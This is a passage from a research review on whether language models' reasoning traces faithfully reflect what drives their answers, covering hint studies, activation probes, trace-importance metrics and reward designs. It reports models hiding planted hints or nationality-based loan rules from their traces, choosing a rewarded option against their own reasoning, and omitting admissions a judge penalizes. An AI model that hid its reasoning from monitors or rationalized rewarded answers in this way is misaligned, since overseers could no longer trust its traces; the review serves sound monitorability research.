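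Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in traces that had led to the right answer, for instance by turning a 2 into a 7 or confidently asserting a wrong option. They deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. A model that then reached a wrong answer had probably followed the false step, while one that recovered had not been constrained by it. However, a model that recovers may still have needed its original working, since it can use the question and the earlier steps to redo the calculation.

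### Reading the answer from inside the model

A more direct approach examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) planted hints in questions for three small models and trained a probe, a simple predictor that takes activations as input, to predict whether a model would switch to the hinted option. They kept only the cases where the reasoning trace didn't mention the hint. Before the model had written a word, the probe predicted the switch about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole trace. A probe applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5 nano.

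Predicting an answer doesn't prove that the trace had no effect on it. A teacher who sees a wrong formula in a pupil's notes can predict a wrong answer, even though the pupil still reaches it by working through the formula. The activations also contained the hint when the model ignored it. For two of the models, a probe at the end of the trace identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time, and it remained accurate when the model had chosen a different option. GPT-5 nano is a small model, so a stronger model might have found more in the traces.

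Probes could easily recover the hinted option at the start of the trace, did little better than chance in the middle, and improved again near the end, which suggests that the model returned to the hint as it approached its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin call every switch to the hinted option "motivated reasoning", but their results don't establish whether the text between the hint and the answer led to the answer or merely preceded it.

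### Rewarding right answers and mentioning hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used planted hints to follow a model through training. They first tested finished models with six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or grading code that revealed the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

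Chen and colleagues then trained a Claude model with outcome rewards on hard mathematics and coding problems, and tested it on other questions that included hints. At first, the model mentioned the hints more often as training went on, with relative increases of 63% on general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and 41% on difficult science questions (GPQA). The rate then leveled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

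The early rise counts against the simple prediction that outcome rewards make traces steadily less faithful. Writing out intermediate steps helps a model solve hard problems, and learning to do so may also make it more likely to write down a hint. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents better alignment of reasoning as a possible spontaneous effect of such training. But the reward favors writing things down only while this leads to more right answers. Mentioning a hint doesn't make an answer more correct, which may be why the rate stopped rising so far short of 100%.

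In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded the model for giving a wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it. The model learned to follow such hints on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six versions of the experiment, it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of its traces. The hint already contained the rewarded answer, so the model didn't need the trace to find it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) likewise identifies badly specified rewards as a reason traces become less useful for monitoring a model.

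Chua and Evans (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*. They compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models, using hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". When this kind of hint changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek model. Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but they used different hints, which probably explains much of the gap.

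The two studies are compatible, because a model can report hints far more often than its predecessors and still omit most of them. Chua and Evans's comparison also can't isolate the effect of outcome rewards, because the ordinary model was trained differently. They found some evidence that training with reward models, which score whole responses, makes models less faithful. R1 may therefore compare well partly because chatbot training made the ordinary model less faithful.

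Reasoning models also write much longer traces, which leaves more room to mention a hint. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, it is typically easier to tell what a model is doing from a longer trace. But length is a poor guide to any single trace. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

### Measuring importance and sufficiency

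Hints test whether a model reports a planted influence. To find out whether ordinary traces matter, Yu and colleagues turned the idea of cutting a trace short into a score called causal importance of reasoning (CIR). Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer after the first k tokens of its trace, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T.

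JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities p and q of a yes-or-no event,

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0, when p and q are equal, to 1, when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a model answers 408 to 17 × 24, and we cut its reasoning trace at four points instead of after every token. In one case the model needs the working to reach 408, while in the other it is fairly sure of the answer almost from the start.

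| Share of trace kept | Needs the working: probability of 408 | JS | Nearly sure at the start: probability of 408 | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0.30 | | 0.004 |

The two traces could be identical. CIR depends on how the model's probabilities change in response to the text, so a reader couldn't determine it from the trace alone.

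A low score can also understate how much a model needed its trace. If we cut a trace at ten points and the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 between the first cut and the second, CIR is only 0.05. A model that finds the answer early and then checks it at length would therefore score almost the same as one that never needed the trace.

For the other score, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), a program removes the answer from the trace, and another model, GPT-4o mini, tries to follow what is left, once with the question and once without it:

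SR = 1 if it gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

A trace that lists 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and adds them would probably score 1. The trace "Multiply the numbers carefully" would score 0 if GPT-4o mini could solve the problem only when given the question. Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a trace can pass with some steps missing.

### What happened on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the 40 puzzle tasks mentioned earlier and rewarded only its answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The results show that better answers don't guarantee better traces. But each score fell on slightly fewer than half of the tasks, so the results don't show that outcome rewards generally make traces worse.

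The scores of a model's traces before training partly predicted their scores afterwards, with correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Gains in accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 with changes in SR, but only 0.17 with changes in CIR, which could easily be due to chance. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where accuracy improved less, SR fell on 63% of tasks.

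In a geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines meet. In a task about rearranging a grid of numbers, it got more answers right while its reasoning traces shrank to general plans with none of the intermediate grids. Another model, Llama 3.2-3B, learned to write only "reasoning process here" before its answers to a logic puzzle, copying the placeholder in its instructions.

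The study's most convincing part is its comparison with models trained to answer without a trace. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, these direct-answer models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than models trained to reason. On the remaining tasks, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. This makes it unlikely that the low scores came mainly from models that found the answer early and then checked it. On the tasks where both scores were low, the model could earn as much reward without a trace, as we would expect from premise 3.

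On the most difficult level of a set of competition mathematics problems, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The gain in accuracy was 45 points, so 50 points isn't a strict threshold. Larger models may also behave differently. With 7 billion parameters, more of the puzzle tasks ended with a high SR, though CIR stayed near zero on some. The figures for a 3-billion-parameter model may therefore not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

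Yu and colleagues also found that the starting traces were part of the problem. For eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, they had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions as if teaching a student. They then trained their model to imitate these solutions, without the final answers, before the usual training on outcomes. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy had stalled at around 30% without any examples, but reached between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

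An outcome reward can only reinforce the kinds of trace that a model already writes. The model apparently wrote useful working for these puzzles too rarely for the reward to reinforce it, and a few dozen examples were enough to change that. Adding CIR or SR directly to the reward also raised both scores and left accuracy about the same, but it did not reliably help on tasks that the model could barely solve beforehand.

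### A trace that leads to the answer and hides its cause

A high CIR would not rule out a misleading trace. For example, researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B descriptions of invented loan applicants, including their age, job, income and nationality, and rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After about 150 training steps, the model's decisions followed this rule 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason.

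Instead, the model described the same finances differently. One applicant earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355. The model wrote that this small deficit was no major concern when the description called him Canadian, but that it made the risk of default relatively high when the description called him American.

The researchers then switched the nationality in the prompt but kept the original trace, using only traces that didn't mention nationality. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. The trace therefore influenced the decision, and a test that cut or swapped traces would have shown that it mattered. Nationality had affected the decision by shaping the trace, without being mentioned in it. This is closer to motivated reasoning than to a justification added afterwards.

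Part of this result is unsurprising, because many traces ended with a remark such as "likely to repay the loan on time", which almost determines the decision. When the researchers let the model add to the old trace before deciding, 75% of the decisions stayed the same. When they deleted the second half of the trace and let the model write a new ending, only 37% did. The model could therefore revise its decision when it was allowed to write more.

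One possible reason the model didn't cite nationality is that chat models hardly ever write that they will reject someone for being American, so training had almost no such statements to reinforce. When the researchers used rules based on more respectable reasons, such as occupation, the model cited the rule modestly more often in some cases and modestly less often in others. The rate tended to rise if citing the attribute had correlated with right answers before training. The experiment is preliminary, and its task requires no reasoning, so it provides little evidence about problems that a model can't solve in one step.

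### Models that judge images

Researchers can more easily separate the trace's effect on the answer from other influences in models that look at pictures, because they can keep the picture and change the text. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe a photograph's flaws and then score its quality. The outcome reward depended on how closely the score matched people's average rating. After training, they replaced each trace with one the same model had written about another photograph, or with meaningless filler of the same length.

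The table shows how well the models' scores ranked the photographs in the same order as people's ratings. A perfect match is 1, and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Own trace | Trace about another photograph | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 7 billion parameters, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 32 billion parameters, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 |
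| 32 billion parameters, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Before training, the models scored the photograph described in the borrowed trace instead of the one they were given. After training, the smaller model mostly scored the photograph it was given, and the larger one fell in between. Li and colleagues conclude that training made the scores depend less on the trace. The filler column complicates this conclusion, because removing the trace's content hardly mattered even before training. The untrained models apparently didn't need their traces, but a wrong one could mislead them. Becoming harder to mislead is an improvement for a model that is supposed to look at the picture.

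The traces improved with training. When the untrained 7-billion-parameter model received the trained model's traces, its score rose from 0.60 to 0.88. But the trained model did almost as well with the untrained model's traces (0.88) as with its own (0.89), so it barely needed the good information about the photographs that its own traces now contained. The larger trained model did depend on its own traces, and its score fell from 0.82 to 0.66 with those of its untrained counterpart. By contrast, Lanham and colleagues found that larger models usually depended less on their traces, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model depends on them.

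Li and colleagues also added a sentence to each training prompt saying whether the photograph came from a good or a bad source. This cue matched people's ratings for about 90% of the training images. The trained model scored 0.88 when the cues fit the ratings and −0.03 when the researchers reversed them. A control model, trained with the same sentences in random order, stayed at about 0.82 either way. Even an arbitrary letter, A or B, had a small effect as a cue. Rewarding outcomes can thus teach a model to rely on a shortcut, regardless of what it writes about blur or noise.

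Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested vision-language models on questions about what is in a picture and where. They found that continued training raised accuracy while traces and answers increasingly disagreed. For example, a model might conclude in its trace that an object faces left and then answer "right". They call this a loss of faithfulness, but note that they measured only whether the trace and the answer agree.

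Such a mismatch is evidence that the model didn't use its trace, not that it rationalized, since a good rationalization would match the answer. A mismatch is less worrying than rationalization in that a reader can see it. Zhao and colleagues also tested five models that others had trained with reinforcement learning, and made them skip their reasoning. Across 25 comparisons, accuracy rose in 12, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 2.3 percentage points. However, the models were less certain of their answers without a trace, so the trace had some effect.

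### Why task difficulty matters

Jia and Mu offer a way to reconcile these results. They tested Gemma-2-9B on three sets of questions and recorded how often it reached a wrong answer after they changed a step.

| Questions | Accuracy without changes | Wrong answer after a changed step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

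The harder the questions were for the model, the more often it followed the false step. The kinds of change differed between the question sets, so Jia and Mu also compared sets with the same kind of change. When they changed only numbers, the model followed the error about 16 times as often in hard multistep arithmetic (64.5%) as in school mathematics. Of the variation they could explain, they attribute 98.8% to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of change.

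That may understate how much the kind of change matters. On the same hard arithmetic, the model followed misleading sentences no more than about a quarter of the time, far less often than altered numbers. Following an error also doesn't show that the model needed to reason. Within the general-knowledge set, the model followed false steps most often on "global facts" (53.7%), a subject that calls more for knowledge than for long chains of reasoning. It may have accepted those steps because it didn't know the answer. Jia and Mu's results are therefore good evidence that a model relies more on its text when it is unsure, but weaker evidence that it uses the text to reason.

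Even so, problem difficulty explains much of the pattern. Under the reward formulas, training selects for useful traces only when they lead to right answers more often. Premise 3 therefore holds on problems the model can solve without written steps, but fails on problems where it needs them. This fits the results on the puzzles that Yu and colleagues' model could learn without a trace, the competition problems on which both scores rose, and the photographs that image models could score without written steps.

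The difficulty of a question matters only when it means the model needs written steps to earn the reward. A hint removes that need, even on a hard question, by supplying an answer to copy. This would explain why the Claude model that Chen and colleagues trained mentioned hints less often on the difficult science questions than on general knowledge, although it should have relied more on its reasoning there. By contrast, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that models often wrote openly in their traces about cheating on programming tasks. Cheating there took some planning, so it was useful for the models to write it down.

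Harder problems do much more to ensure that a model uses its reasoning trace than to keep that trace from being misleading. A model may need twenty written steps to solve a problem and still not mention the remark that led it to start from a particular assumption. The outcome reward favors steps that make a correct answer more likely, but not a sentence that only reports an influence. A trace that the model depends on is also less useful to a monitor than one might hope because, as Jia and Mu point out, the model will follow errors in it too.

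### Hard tasks become easier

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the task. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make a model's traces less useful to a monitor: reasoning without writing anything down, and controlling what it writes in its trace. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, were also better at reasoning without a trace. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace.

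draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction consistently goes with more reasoning ability that needs no trace. If so, a problem that forces one model to work on paper may not force its successor to. Outcome rewards would then lose their indirect preference for traces that matter, even if developers never changed the reward. Much of the pressure would come from pretraining, before any reward for right answers applies.

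However, a model that can solve a problem without a reasoning trace may still use the trace when it has one, just as someone who can add in their head may prefer paper for a long sum. OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, though it expects traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

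## Rewarding a conclusion or a presentable explanation

Rewarding right answers favors useful reasoning on problems that a model can't solve without it. But developers also reward things other than truth, which may include one kind of answer regardless of the facts, such as answers users like, or responses that a judge finds presentable, as in arrangement (d). Both kinds of reward can make a model's explanations misleading, but in different ways.

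### Training toward a fixed conclusion

The idea that such rewards distort a model's reasoning comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users, some of whom liked replies that encouraged harmful habits. The models wrote no reasoning traces during this training. When the researchers later had a model reason before replying, its traces almost always justified the harmful reply, usually by appealing to the user's well-being.

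Williams and colleagues called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). They based this description on reading examples, and they only speculate about the cause of the behavior. One possibility they suggest is that the model had absorbed the justifications it gave to users. The reward can't have selected these traces directly, because training included no traces, so any change in them was a side effect of training on the replies.

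Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested the idea in a controlled experiment. They trained Llama 3 8B in five settings. One rewarded compliance with harmful requests. For the other four, they trained separate models to choose safe options, risky options, smaller immediate rewards, or larger later rewards. The models reasoned before answering, and by the end of ten rounds of training they gave the rewarded kind of answer almost every time. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, apart from a deduction for incorrect formatting.

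The researchers then gave each model new questions, along with written principles that required the opposite of what it had learned. The longer a model had trained, the less it followed the principles and the more it twisted them to fit its trained answer. In one case, the principles required choosing the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate reward. It cited a principle of helpfulness and said of the delayed option, "I may not even need it in a year". A model trained toward safe options found reasons for caution in principles that favored risk, and a model trained toward risk did the reverse.

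The reward formulas suggest one way this could happen. Suppose 60% of a model's traces argue for waiting and lead to that recommendation 95% of the time, while the other 40% argue for the immediate reward and lead to a recommendation to wait only 5% of the time. If training rewards every recommendation to wait, the push toward arguments for waiting is

0.6 × 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.216.

A reward for accuracy would strengthen arguments for waiting only on questions where waiting is better, and arguments against it on the rest, so the model would have to learn to tell these questions apart. A reward for a fixed conclusion strengthens the arguments for waiting on every question, whether those arguments are good or bad.

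### How strong is the evidence?

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the traces from 1 (genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning). To check its ratings, one of the two researchers rated 50 traces on the same scale. The two scores were identical in 27 cases and within one point in 46. When the researchers merged the scores into two groups, 1–2 and 3–5, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

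That is good agreement, but all 50 traces came from one round of one setting, and the check would not reveal a bias that the researcher and Gemini shared. Gemini saw the principles, so it may have rated a trace as motivated partly because the trace contained arguments for the forbidden option. The ratings did closely track disobedience. It would have been useful to also rate the traces with the final recommendation removed.

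A second objection is that the prompt in the four choice settings told the model to say what it thought the right answer was before working through the principles, which encourages the model to defend that answer. Howe and Carroll reply that the principles were already in the prompt when the model gave its answer. They also tried a stricter prompt that told the model to follow the principles. Models followed the principles more often with this prompt, but in most settings they still did so less as training went on. Motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

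The stricter prompt gives the better evidence of motivated reasoning. If a model's answer is fixed before it generates its discussion of the principles, that discussion is closer to post-hoc rationalization. Howe and Carroll did not cut or alter traces to test whether they influenced the final answer, so their results can't fully separate motivated reasoning from post-hoc rationalization. They use "motivated reasoning" for arguments slanted toward a conclusion, whereas Mirtaheri and Belkin use it for any switch to a hinted answer. Slanted reasoning can persuade a weaker reader that the model followed its principles, even when the reasoning is faithful.

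The experiment has other limits. Howe and Carroll ran each training setup once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs, and they mention many other runs that they don't report. Every training example also pushed toward the same conclusion. They ask whether a data set in which only 5% of the examples pushed that way would have a similar effect 5% of the time or not at all.

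The most obvious objection is that Llama 3 8B is small and old. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied related behavior in larger models in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They had models summarize documents that differed only in whether the main claim matched the model's beliefs, and compared how often the summaries reported the claim as written. Llama 3.1 8B did so 7 percentage points less often when the claim contradicted its beliefs. The difference was 26 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Claude reasoned first, it argued in 65% of its traces that the source was misinformation and then declined to report the source's claim.

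Larger models, too, write elaborate arguments for departing from a task. But many of these documents did make false claims, so Claude's arguments may have been sound, even though they addressed something it hadn't been asked. The study also didn't test a reward for one fixed conclusion. And capable models differed, since DeepSeek-V3 both reasoned neutrally and reported the claim 81% of the time. The study makes it less plausible that only small models argue for departing from instructions, but it doesn't show that Howe and Carroll's result would hold for a leading model.

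### When no argument leads to the conclusion

Rewarding a fixed conclusion doesn't always distort the reasoning. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct option was always A. The reward was accurate for every question, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or just by choosing A. They then tested the models on new problems with shuffled options. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, while a copy trained with shuffled options got 67% right.

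Several models still worked out the right number but chose A, so they had learned to ignore their reasoning rather than to argue for A. In one response, the model explicitly rejected A in its trace before selecting it. A judge model found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses and 29% of Llama 3.1 8B's. A simpler check, which compared the last number in the trace with the right answer, gave only 19% and 16%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but by both measures it was far larger than in models trained with shuffled options.

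One likely reason is that mathematics leaves little room for argument. If a calculation comes to 408, it is hard to argue for the option 390, whereas a principle like helpfulness can support almost any recommendation. The hint experiments by Mirtaheri and Belkin fit this explanation. Their models often kept their own answers to algebra problems but switched to the hinted answer considerably more often on questions about everyday knowledge.

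The order of training may also have mattered. Mishra and colleagues first trained the models to give only a letter, then to give a letter followed by reasoning, and finally to reason before answering. A model could therefore have learned to choose A before its reasoning could affect the choice. Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, and the judge found the mismatch in only 5% of the 14B model's responses. But size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B was much more susceptible than the smaller 7B Qwen model.

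### Motives supplied by a prompt

Psychologists usually study motivated reasoning by giving people a cue, not by training them. In a 2014 study, researchers told some participants they would later have to justify their party affiliation. These participants' opinions of an energy law then followed their party's position more closely. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated this and three other political studies with ten language models. The four original studies had 8,558 participants in total.

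The models did not behave like the participants. The researchers compared how models' and people's support for each policy varied across the versions of a study, using a correlation that is 1 when both rank the versions identically. The correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.53. Many models declined to answer, and only three answered often enough to be compared with people on all four studies. In smaller tests, asking the models for reasons or giving them demographic details did not produce the human pattern. Earlier studies that assigned models a persona had found more humanlike motivated reasoning.

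These results are compatible with those of Howe and Carroll. Reminding people of their party loyalty affects those who already have a party, but a chatbot without a persona may have no such loyalty to defend. Howe and Carroll first trained the model to have a preference, then tested whether it would argue for it. Pate and colleagues also compared numerical ratings and didn't analyze the written reasons. Their study is a good reason not to assume that models reproduce human motivated reasoning whenever a prompt imitates a psychology experiment, but it provides little evidence about what models can learn from rewards.

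### Leaving out what the judge dislikes

In arrangement (d), the judge reads the explanation as well as the answer, so training can change what a model mentions without changing how it reaches its answers. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested this with two tasks in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. Each prompt contained a cue and an instruction not to use it.

In the first task, the model answered a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt included a "math book" containing the solution, with an instruction not to consult it. In the second, the model chose "his" or "her" to complete sentences such as one about a client who had heard good reviews of a toolmaker's service. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about professions. To measure the effect of each cue, the researchers replaced the solution with the solution to an unrelated problem, and the profession with a neutral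 word such as "person".

Llama 3.1 8B used the solution even before any further training. It was 18.1 percentage points more accurate with the solution than without it, but the share of its explanations that mentioned using the book differed by only 1.6 points. The experiment tested whether a reward model would make this worse.

A reward model reads only the prompt and the response, so it can penalize use of the solution only when the response admits it. The researchers confirmed this with prepared responses to 200 algebra problems. When the prompt forbade using the solution, the reward model gave correct responses lower scores if they admitted using it. Without that instruction, correct responses scored highly whether or not they admitted using it.

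Ferreira and colleagues then had Llama write 16 responses to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The table compares the selected responses with single responses. The "effect of the cue" is the difference in right or stereotypical answers between prompts with and without the cue.

| | Single response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra: right answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
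| Algebra: admits using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Algebra: effect of the cue | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
| Pronouns: stereotypical answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: admits using a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| Pronouns: effect of the cue | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |

The algebra result is the weaker evidence, although it looks more dramatic. The effect of the cue shrank slightly because selection also raised accuracy without the solution, from about 56% to 79%. Much of the gain therefore came from picking out right answers, which is what a reward model is supposed to do. Admissions fell by two or three responses out of 254, and the model that checked for admissions was right in only 95 of 100 cases. The algebra task does show that selection produced many more right answers, some of which relied on the forbidden solution, while admissions stayed close to zero.

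In the pronoun task, selection nearly tripled the effect of the profession. Stereotypical answers rose by nearly 16 points, while admissions rose by only 7. This is better evidence that the reward model favored responses that used the cue without mentioning it. However, the checker was less reliable on this task, agreeing with the researchers' labels in 79 of 100 cases.

The researchers also trained Llama with DPO on preference pairs built from the reward models' scores. For each pair, they took ten responses and marked the highest-scoring one as better than the lowest. They made eight comparisons, covering both tasks, two reward models and two ways of producing answers. In seven of them, the cue's effect on the answers grew while its effect on admissions grew less or shrank. A smaller Llama model gave similar results.

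Counts of individual explanations gave more mixed results. The researchers called an explanation unfaithful if it didn't mention the cue even though the model gave the right or stereotypical answer only when the cue was present. In the pronoun task, training with the larger reward model raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%. Training with the smaller one left the share about the same, at 13.2%, so the effect evidently depends on which responses the particular reward model scores highly.

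Suppose two responses copy the same solution, but only one admits it, and the reward model gives that one 5 points and the other 8. Training on this pair makes the admission rarer without discouraging the copying, and the rest of the explanation can stay the same. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, by contrast, the reward ignored admissions and favored any argument that ended in the right recommendation. A careful reader can check a strained argument against the principles it misreads, but reading a response more carefully won't reveal that an admission is missing.

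### Showing the reward model what caused the answer

Ferreira and colleagues tried to fix the reward by giving the reward model the missing information. For each response, they removed the cue from the prompt and had the model answer again. If the answer changed, they took this as evidence that the cue had influenced the original answer. They then added a sentence to the original response, such as an admission that the model had used the solutions, before the reward model scored it. In the example above, both responses that copied the solution would now score about 5, and one that solved the problem independently would still score 8.

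The researchers tested two rules for adding the sentence. Under the simpler rule, they added it whenever the answer changed. Under the stricter one, they added it only if the original answer was right or stereotypical and the new one was not. With the best of 16 responses, the stricter rule reduced the cue's effect by 41% in the algebra task and 71% in the pronoun task, compared with 9% and 32% for the simpler rule. Adding the sentence to every response hardly helped, so the improvement came from identifying which answers depended on the cue.

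The repair worked less well in training. With DPO, the two rules reduced the cue's effect on pronouns by about 7 to 8 percentage points. In algebra, the stricter rule reduced it by only 2.4 points, and the simpler one mostly failed. Even so, unfaithful explanations were less common than with the ordinary reward model in 14 of 16 comparisons.

Part of the difficulty is that the simpler rule counts chance changes in an answer as effects of the cue. The stricter rule avoids some of these mistakes, but it requires knowing the right answer or the stereotype. Both rules also require knowing which cue to remove, which is much harder to tell in an ordinary prompt than in one with a planted cue.

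The repair also does more to discourage using the cue than to encourage admitting it. The researchers added the sentence even to responses that already contained an admission, so a model that used the solution earned no extra reward for saying so. Admissions still typically became more common than after training with the ordinary reward model. The repair suits a task in which the model shouldn't use the cue at all, but it would suit a doctor's assistant less well, because the aim there might be to use every relevant fact and report which ones mattered.

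Changing which responses are marked as better can also help, even without a test of what caused the answer. Zahraei and colleagues found that one 70-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, silently reversed the source's claim in 6.2% of its summaries on safety-related topics before DPO and 46.9% afterwards. In a separate experiment, they repeated the DPO stage with preference pairs that marked accurate summaries of claims the model disagreed with as better. The gap between claims the model agreed with and claims it disagreed with fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points. A judge could check each summary against its source, but no such document exists for a model's own reasoning, so Ferreira and colleagues had to run the model again without the cue.

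## Rewards meant to make stated reasons faithful

A developer can try to close the gap in the reward described in Premise 3 by scoring more than the answer. Ferreira and colleagues did this for a planted cue by running the model again without the cue. Other researchers have rewarded explanations that the evidence supports, text that the answer depends on, and reports that name what changed the answer. A model can satisfy any of these rewards without being faithful, but some make that much harder than others.

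### Support for the answer

Outcome rewards reinforce false steps that happen to end in right answers. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, tried to prevent this on questions that combine facts from several documents, such as where a film's director was born. Each question comes with a list of the evidence needed to answer it, and a verifier checks whether each step of the trace relies only on that evidence. FaithRL gives credit only to the supported steps when a response's reward is above average, and otherwise takes credit only from the unsupported steps. Suppose a model finds the director's name in a document, asserts without evidence that he was born in Turin, and happens to be right. GRPO reinforces both steps, while FaithRL reinforces only the first.

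FaithRL also changes the reward for the answer. If a model starts with 54% right answers and 33% wrong ones, the reward is 0.33 for a right answer, -0.54 for a wrong one, and 0 for a needless "I don't know". When the documents contain the answer, answering therefore has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the model has more than a 62% chance of being right.

During training, the share of supported steps in Qwen2.5-7B's traces rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary outcome rewards hardly changed it. The resulting model gave wrong answers about half as often as one trained with GRPO (7.3% versus 14.4%) and was right about equally often. However, most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the new answer reward, which alone lowered them to 8.8%, compared with 12.0% for the step check alone.

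Here, an explanation counts as "faithful" if the evidence supports it, even if it doesn't report what produced the answer. A model that already remembers the director's birthplace could get full credit for a chain of supported steps it never needed. The 82.5% figure also comes from the same kind of check used for the reward. And the method requires training questions with marked evidence, which nobody could supply for an open question like the one about Korda.

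An explanation may also be useless because it would support the opposite answer equally well. In a 2025 example from Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, GPT-4 cites a hotel review's very positive language both as a reason to think the review is genuine and as a reason to think it is fake. Their measure, called PEX, is the weight of evidence that an explanation e gives to a prediction a about a question q:

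PEX = log [P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(not a | q)].

Suppose a model puts the chance that a review is fake at 60% before reading the explanation and 90% after. The log-odds rise from 0.41 to 2.20, so the explanation scores the difference, 1.79. If the chance falls to 50% instead, it scores −0.41. An explanation that fits both answers equally well scores 0, as would those of the tennis commentator who could explain any result.

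Between 62% and 86% of the explanations from three models scored below zero. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because Zhao and Daumé had trained the models to classify reviews without an explanation in the prompt, so adding any text might have lowered the models' confidence. A comparison with irrelevant text would have measured that effect.

Zhao and Daumé then sampled up to 80 explanations for each review and used DPO to favor the highest-scoring ones over the lowest. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points. In a separate test, they trained a second model to imitate the first one's verdicts, using 10 or 20 examples with explanations. They then tested it on new reviews without explanations. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher when the training explanations came from after DPO rather than before.

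A faithful explanation must support the prediction, because one that favors neither answer can't account for the choice between them. But an unfaithful explanation can support it too. In the epilepsy example, the patient's blood count may strongly favor the prediction even though the model based it on the weekday of the appointment. The imitation test has a similar weakness. The first model's verdicts were highly accurate, so explanations that taught the second model the usual signs of a fake review would have helped it predict those verdicts, whether or not the first model had relied on those signs. A good rationalization strongly supports its conclusion, so rewarding PEX could even produce better rationalizations.

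### Text that the answer depends on

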